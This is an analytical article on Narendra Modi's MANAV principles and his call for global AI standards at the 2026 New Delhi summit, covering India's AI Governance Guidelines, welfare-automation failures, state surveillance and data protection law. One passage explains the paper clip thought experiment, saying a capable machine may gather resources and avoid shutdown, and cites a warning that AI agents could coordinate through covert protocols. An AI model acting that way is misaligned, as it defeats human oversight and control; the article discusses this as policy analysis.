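# Modi's MANAV framework and his call for global AI standards at the 2026 New Delhi summit

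## The New Delhi summit and Modi's four statements on AI

At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi asked governments to agree on common principles for AI, as they have for aviation and shipping. He presented five principles of India's own under the acronym MANAV, a Hindi word for "human". He also invited companies to build their AI in India and supply the rest of the world from there. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, counted the summit as the fourth in a series of global AI summits and the first in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

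The proposals drew attention partly because they came from India, which has nearly a billion internet users. The Associated Press (2026) reported that India was using the summit to present itself as a bridge between advanced economies and the Global South, although it lags in building large AI models of its own. The timing also mattered because the day after Modi's main speech, the White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as Perrigo (2026) reported in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*.

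Modi set out his proposals in four statements over six days: a press interview on 17 February, the summit's inaugural speech and remarks to fellow leaders on 19 February, and a radio broadcast on 22 February. He called for a global compact and presented the MANAV principles in separate statements, neither of which mentions the other idea. The inaugural speech does not mention the compact, ships or aircraft.

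### The summit and its predecessors

The summit series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where governments signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. At the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen developers of advanced models, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a review by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. They pledged to attack their own systems to find weak points and to secure their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Modi co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025 with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. By then European governments no longer wanted to be seen only as regulators, according to a participant in all four summits whose account the Carnegie Endowment published. The AI Now Institute, a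 research group critical of the AI industry, describes the series as a shift from safety to action and then to impact, and regards it as a dilution.

None of these summits could make law, so Modi was calling for common global rules at a meeting that could not make them binding. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Guest, Cass-Beggs and colleagues credit the series with winning concrete commitments from governments and industry, but they call it improvised and say it needs a more formal structure. The AI Now Institute says the summits do not feed into traditional multilateral processes. The next summit will be held in Geneva in 2027, according to Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*.

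The New Delhi meeting opened on 16 February at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre, under the motto "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Sources disagree about when it ended because the summit itself finished on 20 February, while the accompanying exhibition ran until the 21st. The government had planned to close the exhibition on the 20th but extended it by a day because of the crowds, as the public broadcaster reported in News On AIR's *Govt extends India AI Impact Expo to Feb 21 following overwhelming response* (2026).

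PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Expo 2026 on 16th February* (2026), a notice on the website of the prime minister's office, announced that the exhibition would have more than 300 pavilions and 600 startups. Perrigo judged that the summit was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for India's AI industry as a venue for diplomacy. Kapoor (2026), in *India AI summit*, named Macron, Pedro Sánchez of Spain and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil among the leaders on the guest list, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google among the executives. China, the second AI power, was almost absent from the summit, which took place in the week of its New Year.

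### The interview: a compact of unstated form

The first statement was an interview with ANI, an Indian news agency. PMIndia published the transcript as *India should be among the top three AI superpowers globally*. Most of the conversation concerned jobs, farming, health care and India's technology industry. When the interviewer asked how the government was protecting Indians from the misuse of AI, Modi replied, "We need a global compact on AI." He said its principles should include effective human oversight, safety-by-design (building safety in from the start), transparency, and strict bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism.

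Later in the same answer, Modi compared AI to aviation and shipping, which he said have global norms that ensure safety and accountability across borders. He said the world must likewise "work towards common principles and standards in AI". He did not use the word "treaty" or say who would draft the compact, who would check that members complied, or what would happen to those that didn't.

Legal form matters because a treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, while states and companies have no legal duty to follow a voluntary framework. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, as is the summit's closing statement, the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration as a set of voluntary principles. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026)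 reports that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it by 21 February. The AI Now Institute objects that voluntary regimes can create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before.

A standard is an agreed specification against which someone can check a product or practice, such as the format of a label or the strength of a ship's hull. Engineers may follow a standard because it is convenient or because a law or treaty obliges them to. "Compact" could cover any of these arrangements. The comparison with aviation and shipping suggests a binding agreement, since the rules in both industries rest on treaties, but another declaration would be enough to set out "common principles".

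In the interview, Modi also offered India as a model for poorer countries, citing its digital public infrastructure, the shared, state-backed digital systems on which others can build services. India's best-known examples are Aadhaar, a digital identity system, and UPI, a payments system. Modi attributed their success to the state's decisions to build them as open public goods that work with one another and to design them from the start for 1.4 billion people of every income and level of literacy. He argued that adding AI to these systems could direct welfare payments better and catch more fraud.

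The AI Now Institute sees the same history as a warning. It points out that automated welfare decisions have locked people out of benefits with little accountability, and that two companies, Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe, dominate payments on India's supposedly open system. Public infrastructure evidently does not prevent a few private companies from dominating the services built on it, which weakens the case for the Indian model as a remedy for monopoly in AI.

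### The inaugural speech: five lines

Modi presented MANAV on 19 February, to an audience of heads of government and technology executives. In the official English text, which PMIndia published, the five principles are, in substance:

- Moral and Ethical Systems: developers should base AI on ethical guidelines.
- Accountable Governance: the rules for AI should be transparent and the oversight "robust".
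- National Sovereignty: data "belongs to those who generate it".
- Accessible and Inclusive: instead of being a monopoly, AI should be a "multiplier".
- Valid and Legitimate: AI has to be "lawful and verifiable".

Modi gave each principle a single line before moving on to the future of work. The lines are thin as policy, since hardly any government opposes ethical guidelines or lawful AI. Modi did not say whose guidelines he meant, who would do the overseeing, or what people should be able to verify about an AI system.

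The line about data comes closest to a disputable claim, and Indian officials varied its wording. In PMIndia's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a press summary of the same speech, data belongs to "its rightful owner". Three days later Modi published a signed article in the *Jerusalem Post*, which his website reproduces as narendramodi.in's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), and changed the principle to "respect for national rights over data". A farmer who generates data, a company with legal title to it and a state with rights over it are three different parties. Translation may explain some of the difference between the first two versions, but it is hard to see how it could explain the third.

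The fuller explanation of MANAV came the same day from the government's press office, in Press Information Bureau's *PM Narendra Modi’s Human-Centric AI Odyssey* (2026). The Bureau matched each principle with Indian policies:

| Principle | Policies the Press Information Bureau cited |
|---|---|
| Moral and Ethical Systems | AI and digital literacy in schools under the National Education Policy 2020; a Guinness World Record for 250,946 pledges in a campaign for responsible AI |
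| Accountable Governance | The IndiaAI Mission; India's AI Governance Guidelines |
| National Sovereignty | The India Semiconductor Mission; trusted data governance frameworks; secure digital public infrastructure |
| Accessible and Inclusive | Shared computing power, datasets and models for startups and researchers |
| Valid and Legitimate | The 2026 amendment to the information technology rules, covering content made with AI; research projects on bias, privacy and auditing |

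All of these policies already existed or were under way. MANAV seems to be more a new label for them than their source, and a record number of online pledges is weak evidence that anyone's AI is ethical. The Bureau also wrote that Modi had called fairness a non-negotiable principle and asserted that sovereignty extends to data, algorithms and digital infrastructure, but the official text of the speech contains neither remark. The Bureau may have interpreted the government's intentions fairly.

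Outside the five lines, Modi did call for global standards in the speech, but this appeal was narrower than the compact of two days before. It concerned deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that pass as real people or events. He said digital content should carry "authenticity labels", as food carries nutrition labels, so that people can tell what is real and what a machine has made. He wanted watermarks (hidden signals in AI-made content that a matching detector can find) and clear standards for identifying where content comes from. Of everything he proposed that week, this comes closest to something that engineers could specify and inspectors could test.

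He also criticized unnamed countries and companies that treat AI as a "strategic asset" and develop it in secret. He argued that sharing code would let millions of young people make AI safer and better. He closed the speech by inviting industry to "Design and Develop in India. Deliver to the World. Deliver to Humanity." He reasoned that any AI model that succeeds in a country as diverse as India can work anywhere. He offered no evidence for this, but he had made part of the argument in the interview, where he said that systems trained mainly on English or urban data may serve rural people and speakers of regional languages badly. A developer who solves that problem in India has at least solved one that developers elsewhere will also face.

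### The plenary remarks and the radio broadcast

Later statements added detail on ethics and a claim about the summit itself. Modi addressed the leaders' plenary on the same day as the speech. The official record, PMIndia's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), is a summary in the third person, so its phrasing belongs partly to his office. He made three suggestions:

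1. Those who train AI should respect data sovereignty, the claim to control the data one produces, and should work within a "trusted global data framework".
2. AI platforms should replace the "black box" with a "glass box", so that outsiders can see and verify their safety rules.
3. Clear human values should guide AI.

In his second suggestion, Modi asked companies to open up their safety rules, which they could do now. This is a smaller request than the image implies, because researchers who call AI a black box usually mean that nobody can fully read the inner workings of a trained model. For the third, he cited the "paper clip problem", a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is making paper clips uses up all the world's resources. The organisers at Bletchley Park had been preoccupied with this sort of danger, and Modi's use of the example contrasts oddly with his declaration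 in the inaugural speech that "India does not see fear in AI."

In his plenary remarks, Modi also gave figures for the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that funds computing power, datasets, models, training and safety work. The Press Information Bureau gives its budget as more than ₹10,300 crore, or 103 billion rupees. Modi told the leaders that the programme already offered 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and would add 24,000 within six months. Its dataset platform, AIKosh, had shared more than 7,500 datasets and 270 models.

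On 22 February Modi addressed a domestic audience in *Mann Ki Baat*, his monthly radio programme. According to the transcript on PMIndia, he called the summit "a turning point" in how the world will use the power of AI, and "the biggest AI summit ever". His inaugural speech had used "turning point" for the great technological changes in history, including AI, and it is a far bolder claim to make about a conference. As examples of the summit's success, he described two exhibits that he said had impressed foreign leaders. At the stand of Amul, a dairy cooperative, visitors saw an AI assistant that helps farmers look after their cattle at any hour. The other exhibit used AI to sharpen images of a manuscript of the *Sushruta Samhita*, an ancient Indian medical treatise, turn them into machine-readable text, have an avatar read the text aloud, and translate it. Modi did not mention MANAV, the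 compact or the Declaration.

Modi brought MANAV and the transport comparison together four months later, at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June. Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (2026) is also a little more specific about what governments might borrow from civil aviation and maritime transport. Modi proposed common standards, shared frameworks for testing AI, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. He again did not specify a legal form.

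## Moral systems and accountable governance: what India's rules require

The first two MANAV principles, Moral and Ethical Systems and Accountable Governance, belong together because ethical guidelines mean little unless somebody has to answer for breaking them. The government cites a set of guidelines, a safety institute and a mass pledge in support of these principles, but none of the three had legal force in early December 2026. India's only binding rules specific to AI concern synthetic content. They apply to online intermediaries and date from 20 February 2026, the day after Modi's speech, according to the law firm CMS in *AI laws and regulation in India*.

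### GPS, paper clips and the glass box

Modi explained human control over AI by comparing it with satellite navigation. GPS "suggests the route, but the final decision of direction is ours," he said in his inaugural speech (PMIndia, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The comparison works for a driver, who can see the road and loses little by ignoring the advice. It works less well in a government office, where a clerk may accept whatever the software recommends and the person affected never sees the recommendation. It fails where machines act faster than people can follow. Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) concede in *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the document on which most of India's policy rests, that direct human oversight is ineffective in high-speed trading, and they suggest circuit breakers and automated checks instead.

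According to PMIndia's summary of his plenary remarks, Modi drew a similar lesson from the paper clip problem, concluding that humans must always determine the direction of technology. But in the thought experiment a human does determine the direction, because the owner asks for paper clips and the machine makes them. Disaster follows because the goal leaves out everything else that people value, and because almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. People therefore also need to be able to notice that they have chosen a bad goal and stop the machine while they still can. Ravindran and colleagues address this problem more directly. They recommend human review at critical decision points, regular monitoring and audit trails, and they warn that AI agents might coordinate through covert protocols.

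The "glass box" of visible and verifiable safety rules is the most practical of the three ideas. A company can make a rule visible by posting it on a website, but verification takes more work. If a developer promises that its model will not help anyone write malicious software, an outsider who wants to check needs the exact rule, including its exceptions for security researchers, and the version of the model to which it applies. The developer would also have to publish how many requests its testers tried, in which languages, and how often the model complied. Languages matter in India because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Telugu.

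Published results are still the company's own account. A glass box would require independent evaluators to have access to the same model that the public uses, freedom to write their own tests, and a guarantee that they could publish a bad result without losing that access. Modi did not ask for any of this in detail. Ravindran and colleagues recommend that companies publish transparency reports, which could include the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and that auditors or standards bodies validate what companies report. Companies may send sensitive material to regulators in confidence, and they are not required to give outside evaluators access.

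### The Governance Guidelines

India's IT ministry published the Guidelines in November 2025, three months before Modi announced MANAV. The drafting committee, under Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, revised an earlier draft that had drawn more than 2,500 public submissions. It adapted seven principles, or "sutras", from a Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance:

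1. Trust is the foundation
2. People first
3. Innovation over restraint
4. Fairness and equity
5. Accountability
6. Understandable by design
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability

The third has the clearest consequences for policy. Where other things are equal, the committee prefers responsible innovation to "cautionary restraint". It advises regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they are necessary, and it concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. The main requests in the Guidelines, and what happens to those who ignore them, are as follows:

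| Recommendation | Who should act | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Publish reports on the risk of harm in India | Developers and deployers of AI | No penalty; competitors, civil society or a parliamentary committee may press them |
| Offer a complaints channel in several languages and answer within a reasonable time | Organisations that deploy AI | No penalty yet; the committee wants the channel to be mandatory |
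| Report harmful incidents to a national database | Companies, public bodies and individuals | No penalty, by design |
| Keep human oversight or automatic safeguards | Operators in sensitive sectors | A regulator can act only if an existing law applies |
| Clarify who is liable for harm and amend the law where needed | The government | The present uncertainty continues |

The committee proposes graded liability, in which a party's responsibility would depend on its function, the risk it could anticipate and the care it took. A developer that tested its product thoroughly would presumably owe less than a customer who ignored its warnings. The principle is reasonable, but the committee does not say how much less the developer would owe, or who pays when everyone took reasonable care. It also cites the Reserve Bank report's call for tolerance of a company's first or one-off error, which would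 do little for the person harmed.

Some of the committee's questions were still open months later. It doubted that AI systems which generate content could claim the legal immunity that India gives to intermediaries, companies that only carry other people's material. In the summer of 2026, a member of parliament asked the government whether chatbots count as intermediaries. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that it depends on the service, its functions and the applicable provisions (Nadkarni, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, 2026). Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in October the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, issued a discussion paper on how existing legal doctrines apply when AI agents from several suppliers act on their own and something goes wrong. The paper may help companies write their contracts,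 but it creates no new rights for people harmed by an agent.

An incident database without penalties involves a trade-off. People report mistakes more readily when a report cannot lead to a fine, and India has little systematic evidence of how AI causes harm there. But the database could record the same failure hundreds of times without giving anyone a reason to fix it. The committee recommends a separate system for individual complaints, so a report to the database would not itself get the victim a remedy. Its action plan schedules the working database for the medium term, after the new institutions and the first risk assessments.

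On 15 February 2026, the government's Press Information Bureau published an explainer, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), which acknowledges that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability", that liability is unclear, and that users often have no effective way to complain. Four days later, the Bureau's document on MANAV described the IndiaAI Mission and the same Guidelines as a "transparent regulatory architecture" that ensures AI systems remain explainable and lawful. The earlier description is the accurate one, because voluntary guidelines cannot ensure that AI systems meet these standards.

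### A council, an institute and a quarter of a million pledges

The committee also proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group to coordinate policy. The government's principal scientific adviser would chair it, and the telecoms, competition, data protection and financial regulators would have seats. On 13 April 2026 the IT ministry announced an AI Governance and Economic Group, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it, and the scientific adviser is an ordinary member. The membership list in Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* includes no regulators.

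The new group has the tasks that the committee proposed, such as issuing guidelines to hold companies to Indian law. It also has several economic tasks, including forecasting AI's effect on jobs and sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The sorting could matter a great deal to accountability if the group put a welfare or policing system in the "defer" category. But the minister responsible for promoting AI now leads the group that reviews how well the government controls it, and the regulators who would have to enforce any rules are not members.

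Those regulators can still act within their own sectors. According to Rai (2026) in *TRAI & AI*, the telecoms regulator released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems on 30 October 2026.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is the closest thing India has to a body that inspects AI systems under Modi's "glass box" principle. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission and is a hub that draws on other research institutions. Ravindran and colleagues want it to test AI systems for risks, draft standards and testing methods, advise regulators, and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. They do not propose giving it the power to demand access to a model, delay a release or impose a fine, and enforcement would stay with the sector regulators. A developer could refuse to cooperate with the institute without breaching any duty in the Guidelines.

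Research on responsible AI is further along than inspection of AI systems. By late July 2026 the IndiaAI Mission was supporting thirteen responsible AI projects, according to government figures that Nadkarni cites. They cover bias reduction, explanations of AI decisions, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment. These projects may produce tools for auditors, but someone still has to order the audits. The Press Information Bureau's document on MANAV mentions this research but not the institute, although an institute that tests AI systems would seem to illustrate "robust oversight" better than most of the policies it lists.

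The pledge campaign, which collected a record 250,946 pledges in 24 hours, required even less of anyone. The Bureau wrote that the pledges had turned ethical AI from a policy principle into a "collective national commitment", but it described no way to check whether people keep their pledges and no consequence for breaking them. The campaign may have raised awareness, but it gave nobody a new way to hold developers or officials to account.

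MANAV has had little visible effect on these instruments. The Guidelines predate it, and neither the Bureau's explainer of 15 February nor the terms of reference of the group that the ministry set up in April mentions it. Modi still uses the acronym abroad, and IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) recorded him doing so at the VivaTech conference in Paris on 18 June. So far, India seems to have used it more in diplomacy than in rule-making.

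### One family's rice

A case from Hyderabad, in the southern state of Telangana, shows how the lack of binding duties can affect people. A widow lost her family's subsidised rice because a computer system wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. The state used the system, Samagra Vedika, to help decide which households were too well off for benefits, and officials accepted its result. Thousands of other families also lost benefits and had to prove their poverty to get them back. Al Jazeera reported the case in 2024, and *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) uses it to argue for an Indian AI act.

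On paper, officials followed Modi's GPS rule throughout, since the computer made suggestions and they made the decisions. The rule did not help because nobody had to check the suggestions against the facts.

The Guidelines came later, but a family in the same position today could try to use them. The principle "understandable by design" suggests that someone should explain the decision, and the committee recommends technical measures to make automated decisions about life or livelihood more transparent, but neither creates an enforceable right. The family could look for a complaints channel, which every organisation that deploys AI should offer. However, the practical advice in the Guidelines is for industry and regulators, with no separate list of duties for government departments that use AI on citizens. The family could also report the mistake to the incident database once it exists, but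 doing so would not restore their rice.

Liability would be equally hard to settle. The supplier may have written a poor matching rule, the department may have used it without testing it on common names, and the official may have cancelled the ration card without a visit. Under graded liability, all three might bear some responsibility, but no one has yet set the grades. The committee's annex lists existing laws that apply to AI harms such as deepfakes, misleading advertisements and discrimination in hiring, but it has no entry for the wrongful loss of a welfare benefit.

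Pattanaik writes that no law required an official to explain the decision or review it, which goes too far if it means Indian law as a whole. The Right to Information Act 2005 requires public authorities to give reasons for administrative decisions to the people affected, and the National Food Security Act 2013 requires states to appoint district officers to hear ration complaints. Data protection law may also apply to the false record. But these laws help mainly after a family has lost its food, and they depend on a poor household knowing it can complain and having the time to do so. A duty to check a computer match before acting on it would put the work on the department that made the mistake.

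The Indian lawyer Usha Ramanathan sees the same pattern in Aadhaar. In an interview published as Ramanathan (2026), *AI for Development*, she says that she and other campaigners correctly predicted that elderly people, manual workers and women would have trouble proving their identity. She says there was "no feedback loop" because officials left it to the public to make the system work. Ramanathan is a long-standing opponent of Aadhaar, and the interview does not measure how common these failures are. Her point about incentives does not depend on how common they are, because an agency that faces no consequences for wrongly turning someone away has little reason to find out how often it does so.

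### Surveillance and the state's own use of AI

Critics have documented other cases in which the state is the user of AI. Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) collects several of them:

- **Police cameras at the summit.** Delhi Police installed 500 cameras at the venue and used more than 4,000 AI-enabled cameras across the city. Software compared live faces with police databases that included repeat protesters, and some officers wore smart glasses linked to the system.
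- **Food for mothers and children.** In July 2025 a programme that feeds about 47 million pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children introduced face scans. Decode, an Indian investigative newsroom, found that the software failed to recognise women whose faces had changed since their Aadhaar photographs through pregnancy, illness or age.
- **Airports.** DigiYatra, a face recognition app for air passengers, is officially voluntary, but the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, says that passengers face pressure to enrol. Private companies own about 75 percent of the foundation that runs it, which puts it outside the right-to-information law.

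The evidence is uneven. Any host of so many heads of government would guard them closely, so the number of cameras is weak evidence by itself. The inclusion of repeat protesters is more serious, because protest is lawful and the Guidelines neither limit who may be put on such a list nor help a person get off it. On the food programme, Global Voices reports that almost half of those entitled had not received food by the end of 2025 because the system could not recognise them. It does not separate failed scans from other causes, so it is unclear how many people went without food because of failed scans. Even a rate of 1 percent would be grave, since 1 percent of 47 million is 470,000 people.

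CSOH, a research group that studies organised hate, argued before the summit that unregulated AI was worsening the surveillance and repression of India's religious minorities. Amnesty International said during the summit that facial recognition and automated decisions were restricting civic space and harming the poor most.

These uses are likely to grow. After the summit, ministries submitted about 762 suggestions for where and how to apply AI, according to Nadkarni. Pattanaik observes that almost all of India's existing rules concern platforms and private companies. The drafting committee's survey of foreign rules includes an alternative, New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, which sets out commitments for algorithms that government agencies use. A private bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill 2025, would require ethical reviews and bias audits and would restrict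 some surveillance, but Parliament had not enacted it by April 2026.

### The case for waiting, and the government's change of mind

For most of this period, the government held that existing laws were enough and that early regulation would slow innovation. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said in December 2025, "under no circumstances do we want to get in the way of innovation." Rediff's *AI Regulation* quotes him as saying he was inclined to avoid a new law unless India absolutely had to have one.

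This argument has some merit. Fraud is already a crime whether or not the fraudster uses a deepfake, and a second law against it would add little. India has also regulated AI hastily before. In March 2024 the ministry told AI companies to get government permission before releasing "unreliable" models, then dropped the demand about two weeks later after industry protested. Pattanaik takes the episode as a reason to prefer an act of Parliament to rules that one ministry can make and unmake by itself, but it supports the government's caution equally well.

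Innovation is a good reason to regulate developers lightly, but a poor reason to leave the state's own decisions on welfare and policing unchecked. No startup would lose a customer if an official had to visit a family before cancelling its ration card, or if the police had to tell a court whom they put on a watchlist.

By the middle of 2026 the government no longer thought existing laws were enough. In April, Aryan's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026) reported that officials expected the new coordinating group to seek a single legal framework for companies that offer AI in India. In July Krishnan said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to DT Next's *Roll out of separate AI law in offing, says Krishnan*. Later that month he said that even the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access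 to some of the most advanced models. He still wanted safeguards that would not stifle innovation, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days that would cover safety, a "human-first approach", skills, inclusion and the restriction of harms (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). He said that a law alone could not regulate AI and called for a "techno-legal" approach, which means building legal requirements into a system's design. In the Hyderabad case, this could be software that blocks the cancellation of a ration card until an official has recorded a visit to the household. It is unclear whether the government intends such measures for its own departments, since the officials quoted on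 the planned law have spoken mainly about companies and platforms.

On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the consultation paper's delay on recent advances in AI. Vaishnaw had said the paper would form the basis of the regulations, so any binding rules are likely to be delayed too.

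## National sovereignty: who has rights over data

Parliament has passed an act on personal data, so the National Sovereignty principle has a firmer legal basis than MANAV's principles on ethics and accountability. But the act only partly supports Modi's wording. It gives people some control over data about them but not ownership, it lets the government exempt its own agencies, and most of it does not take effect until May 2027. Writers and publishers may have even less control over their work. A government committee has proposed that AI developers should pay for copyrighted material but should not need permission to use it, and a Delhi judge has provisionally ruled that OpenAI did not infringe copyright by training on a news agency's articles without a licence.

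### Three meanings of one Hindi phrase

Modi's Hindi wording was "jiska data, uska adhikar", which Business Today's *PM Modi presents MANAV Vision at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) translated as "your data, your right". More literally, it means "whose data, theirs the right", and *adhikar* is the ordinary word for a right or entitlement. In the official English text, data "belongs to those who generate it", which makes the right more like property. The press summary and The Statesman's *AI's command must remain in human hands* (2026) both use the phrase "rightful owner", which is circular because the dispute is about who that owner is.

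Several people can hold rights over the same data, whereas an owner can usually exclude everyone else. When a customer pays a shopkeeper by phone, the customer, the shopkeeper and the bank all help generate the record, and each can keep a copy without depriving the others. The official English wording offers no way to choose among them.

The phrase can bear at least three meanings, each of which needs different laws:

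| Meaning | What it would require | Closest Indian policy |
|---|---|---|
| A person's right over data about them | Consent, access, deletion, and an authority that enforces them | Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 |
| The state's jurisdiction over data produced in India | Power to limit transfers abroad and to inspect what foreign companies hold | Transfer rules under the same act; the Reserve Bank's rules on payment data |
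| The nation's capacity to build AI | Chips, data centres, skilled people and plentiful training data | India Semiconductor Mission; IndiaAI Mission |

These aims conflict in practice. A national speech model needs thousands of hours of recordings, and every speaker who refuses or withdraws consent reduces the supply. A government with jurisdiction over data can protect its citizens from a foreign company, but it may also want to read the data itself. Strict limits on transferring data abroad may discourage the foreign companies whose investment India wants.

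Modi's speech leans towards the personal meaning, as he also said that AI must not reduce people to "mere data points or raw material". The Press Information Bureau's explanation of the principle, published the same day, leaned towards the national meaning. It covered critical datasets, chips, cloud services and Indian models, but not the people who generate the data, and described the goal as "technological self-reliance without digital isolation".

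Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, a research firm in Bengaluru, welcomed Modi's phrase because it linked sovereignty to people's rights at a time when companies sell sovereignty as a service. In The Wire's *AI Sovereignty Cannot Mean Outsourcing Infrastructure and Onboarding Users to US Systems*, she distinguishes users, who can only accept a company's terms, from rights holders, who have the standing to negotiate them. But she points out that India signed agreements at the summit on computing power, data centres and data-sharing, which she says deepened its dependence on American companies. Her criticism mixes the personal and national meanings of sovereignty, and a remedy for one may not help with the other, because an Indian AI company can ignore its users' wishes as easily as an American one.

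### What the data protection act gives a person

The 2023 act covers digital data about an identifiable person, whom it calls the "data principal". A company or public body that decides how to use the data is a "data fiduciary". Both terms come from relationships of trust, such as a lawyer's with a client. The act does not call anyone the owner of the data. A fiduciary generally needs the person's consent to use the data for a stated purpose, although the act lists several uses that don't require consent.

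EY's *Transforming data privacy* lists the main rights a person gains: to see, correct and erase their data, to complain, and to name someone to exercise these rights for them. Fiduciaries must report a breach within 72 hours and, according to Bar and Bench's *MeitY notifies final Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*, answer a request to exercise these rights within 90 days.

Almost none of this applied in early December 2026. The IT ministry began bringing the act and its rules into force in stages on 14 November 2025, when it also set up a four-member Data Protection Board. The substantive provisions take effect on 14 May 2027 according to *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules*, by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, or on 13 May according to another firm, Hogan Lovells. So when Modi declared that data belongs to those who generate it, Indians could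 not yet use the act to make a company show them the data it held on them or delete it.

Even from May 2027, the act will leave large gaps. It does not cover data that people have made public themselves, including many of the social media posts that AI developers collect. It also exempts processing for research if the researchers follow prescribed standards and nobody uses the results to make a decision about a particular person. AI developers will probably argue that training a model counts as research.

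The widest exemption is for the state. Section 17 of the act lets the central government exempt any state body on grounds that include security, public order and "sovereignty and integrity of India". The clause makes national sovereignty a reason to take away a person's rights over data, whereas MANAV presents the two as the same principle. The right to correct and erase personal data also applies only to what a person has consented to share. It might not have helped the widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice, because her trouble began when the state matched records from its own databases.

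The act also provides no compensation for people who suffer a loss. The Board can fine a company, but the money goes to the government. Section 43A of the Information Technology Act 2000 lets people claim compensation when a company's careless security causes them loss, but the new act repeals it in May 2027.

### Transfers abroad and the trade agreement with Britain

India has moved away from strict control over where data goes. The 2025 rules let companies send personal data abroad, subject to any further conditions the government sets, according to CNBC-TV18's *Government notifies DPDP rules, sets 18-month roadmap for data protection regime* (2025). Large fiduciaries must keep in India any categories of personal data the government specifies. The practical effect depends almost entirely on what ministers specify. They could let nearly all personal data leave the country or, without a new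 act of Parliament, stop the largest companies from sending their most valuable data abroad.

Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, regret the change. In *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*, an interview with Kalia, they recall that India once took distinctive positions, such as limiting cross-border data flows and recognising that communities have rights over non-personal data (data that does not identify an individual, such as soil readings from a district's farms). They think its present position, as seen in the negotiations with Britain, is close to the agenda of large technology companies.

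India's trade agreement with Britain took effect on 15 July 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *India-UK free trade agreement comes into force* (2026). Its digital chapter was unusual for India. When the talks ended in 2025, only two of India's 21 trade agreements, with Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had such a chapter, and both were limited in scope or non-binding, according to *India-UK Trade Deal Sets a New Benchmark for India's Digital Trade* by the think tank ORF America. ORF America wrote this before the text was published and expected commitments on cross-border data flows.

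The final text postpones that question. According to Rediff's *India-UK Trade Pact*, Prasada, the junior IT minister, said that the agreement has no provisions on data localisation (requirements to keep data in the country) but does provide for a review. Under the review clause, Article 12.20, if India later accepts rules on data flows, localisation or personal data protection in an agreement with another country, Britain can require talks aimed at adding similar rules to its own agreement with India. Trade Notes' *India-UK CETA*, an analysis by a former legal adviser to Australia's trade negotiators, stresses that this is only a duty to consult. The law firm JSA concludes in its *India-UK CETA* (2025) that India keeps room for localisation rules such as the Reserve Bank's on payment data.

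India gave up more over algorithms, which the Press Information Bureau had included in the sovereignty principle. Software owners "cannot be made to transfer or disclose source code", according to the British government's summary of the chapter, *UK-India CETA Chapter 12* (2025). Prasada listed exceptions for government procurement, critical infrastructure, regulators, courts and bodies that check whether products meet standards. An Indian regulator could probably still inspect a British company's code during an investigation, but India could not make every British company hand over its code as a condition of doing business. Bot Populi, a site critical of the technology industry, expects foreign technology companies to benefit most and to use the agreement against Indian regulation. The exceptions make that less likely, and most of the companies that India worries about are American. The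 agreement may matter more as a starting point for India's talks with larger partners.

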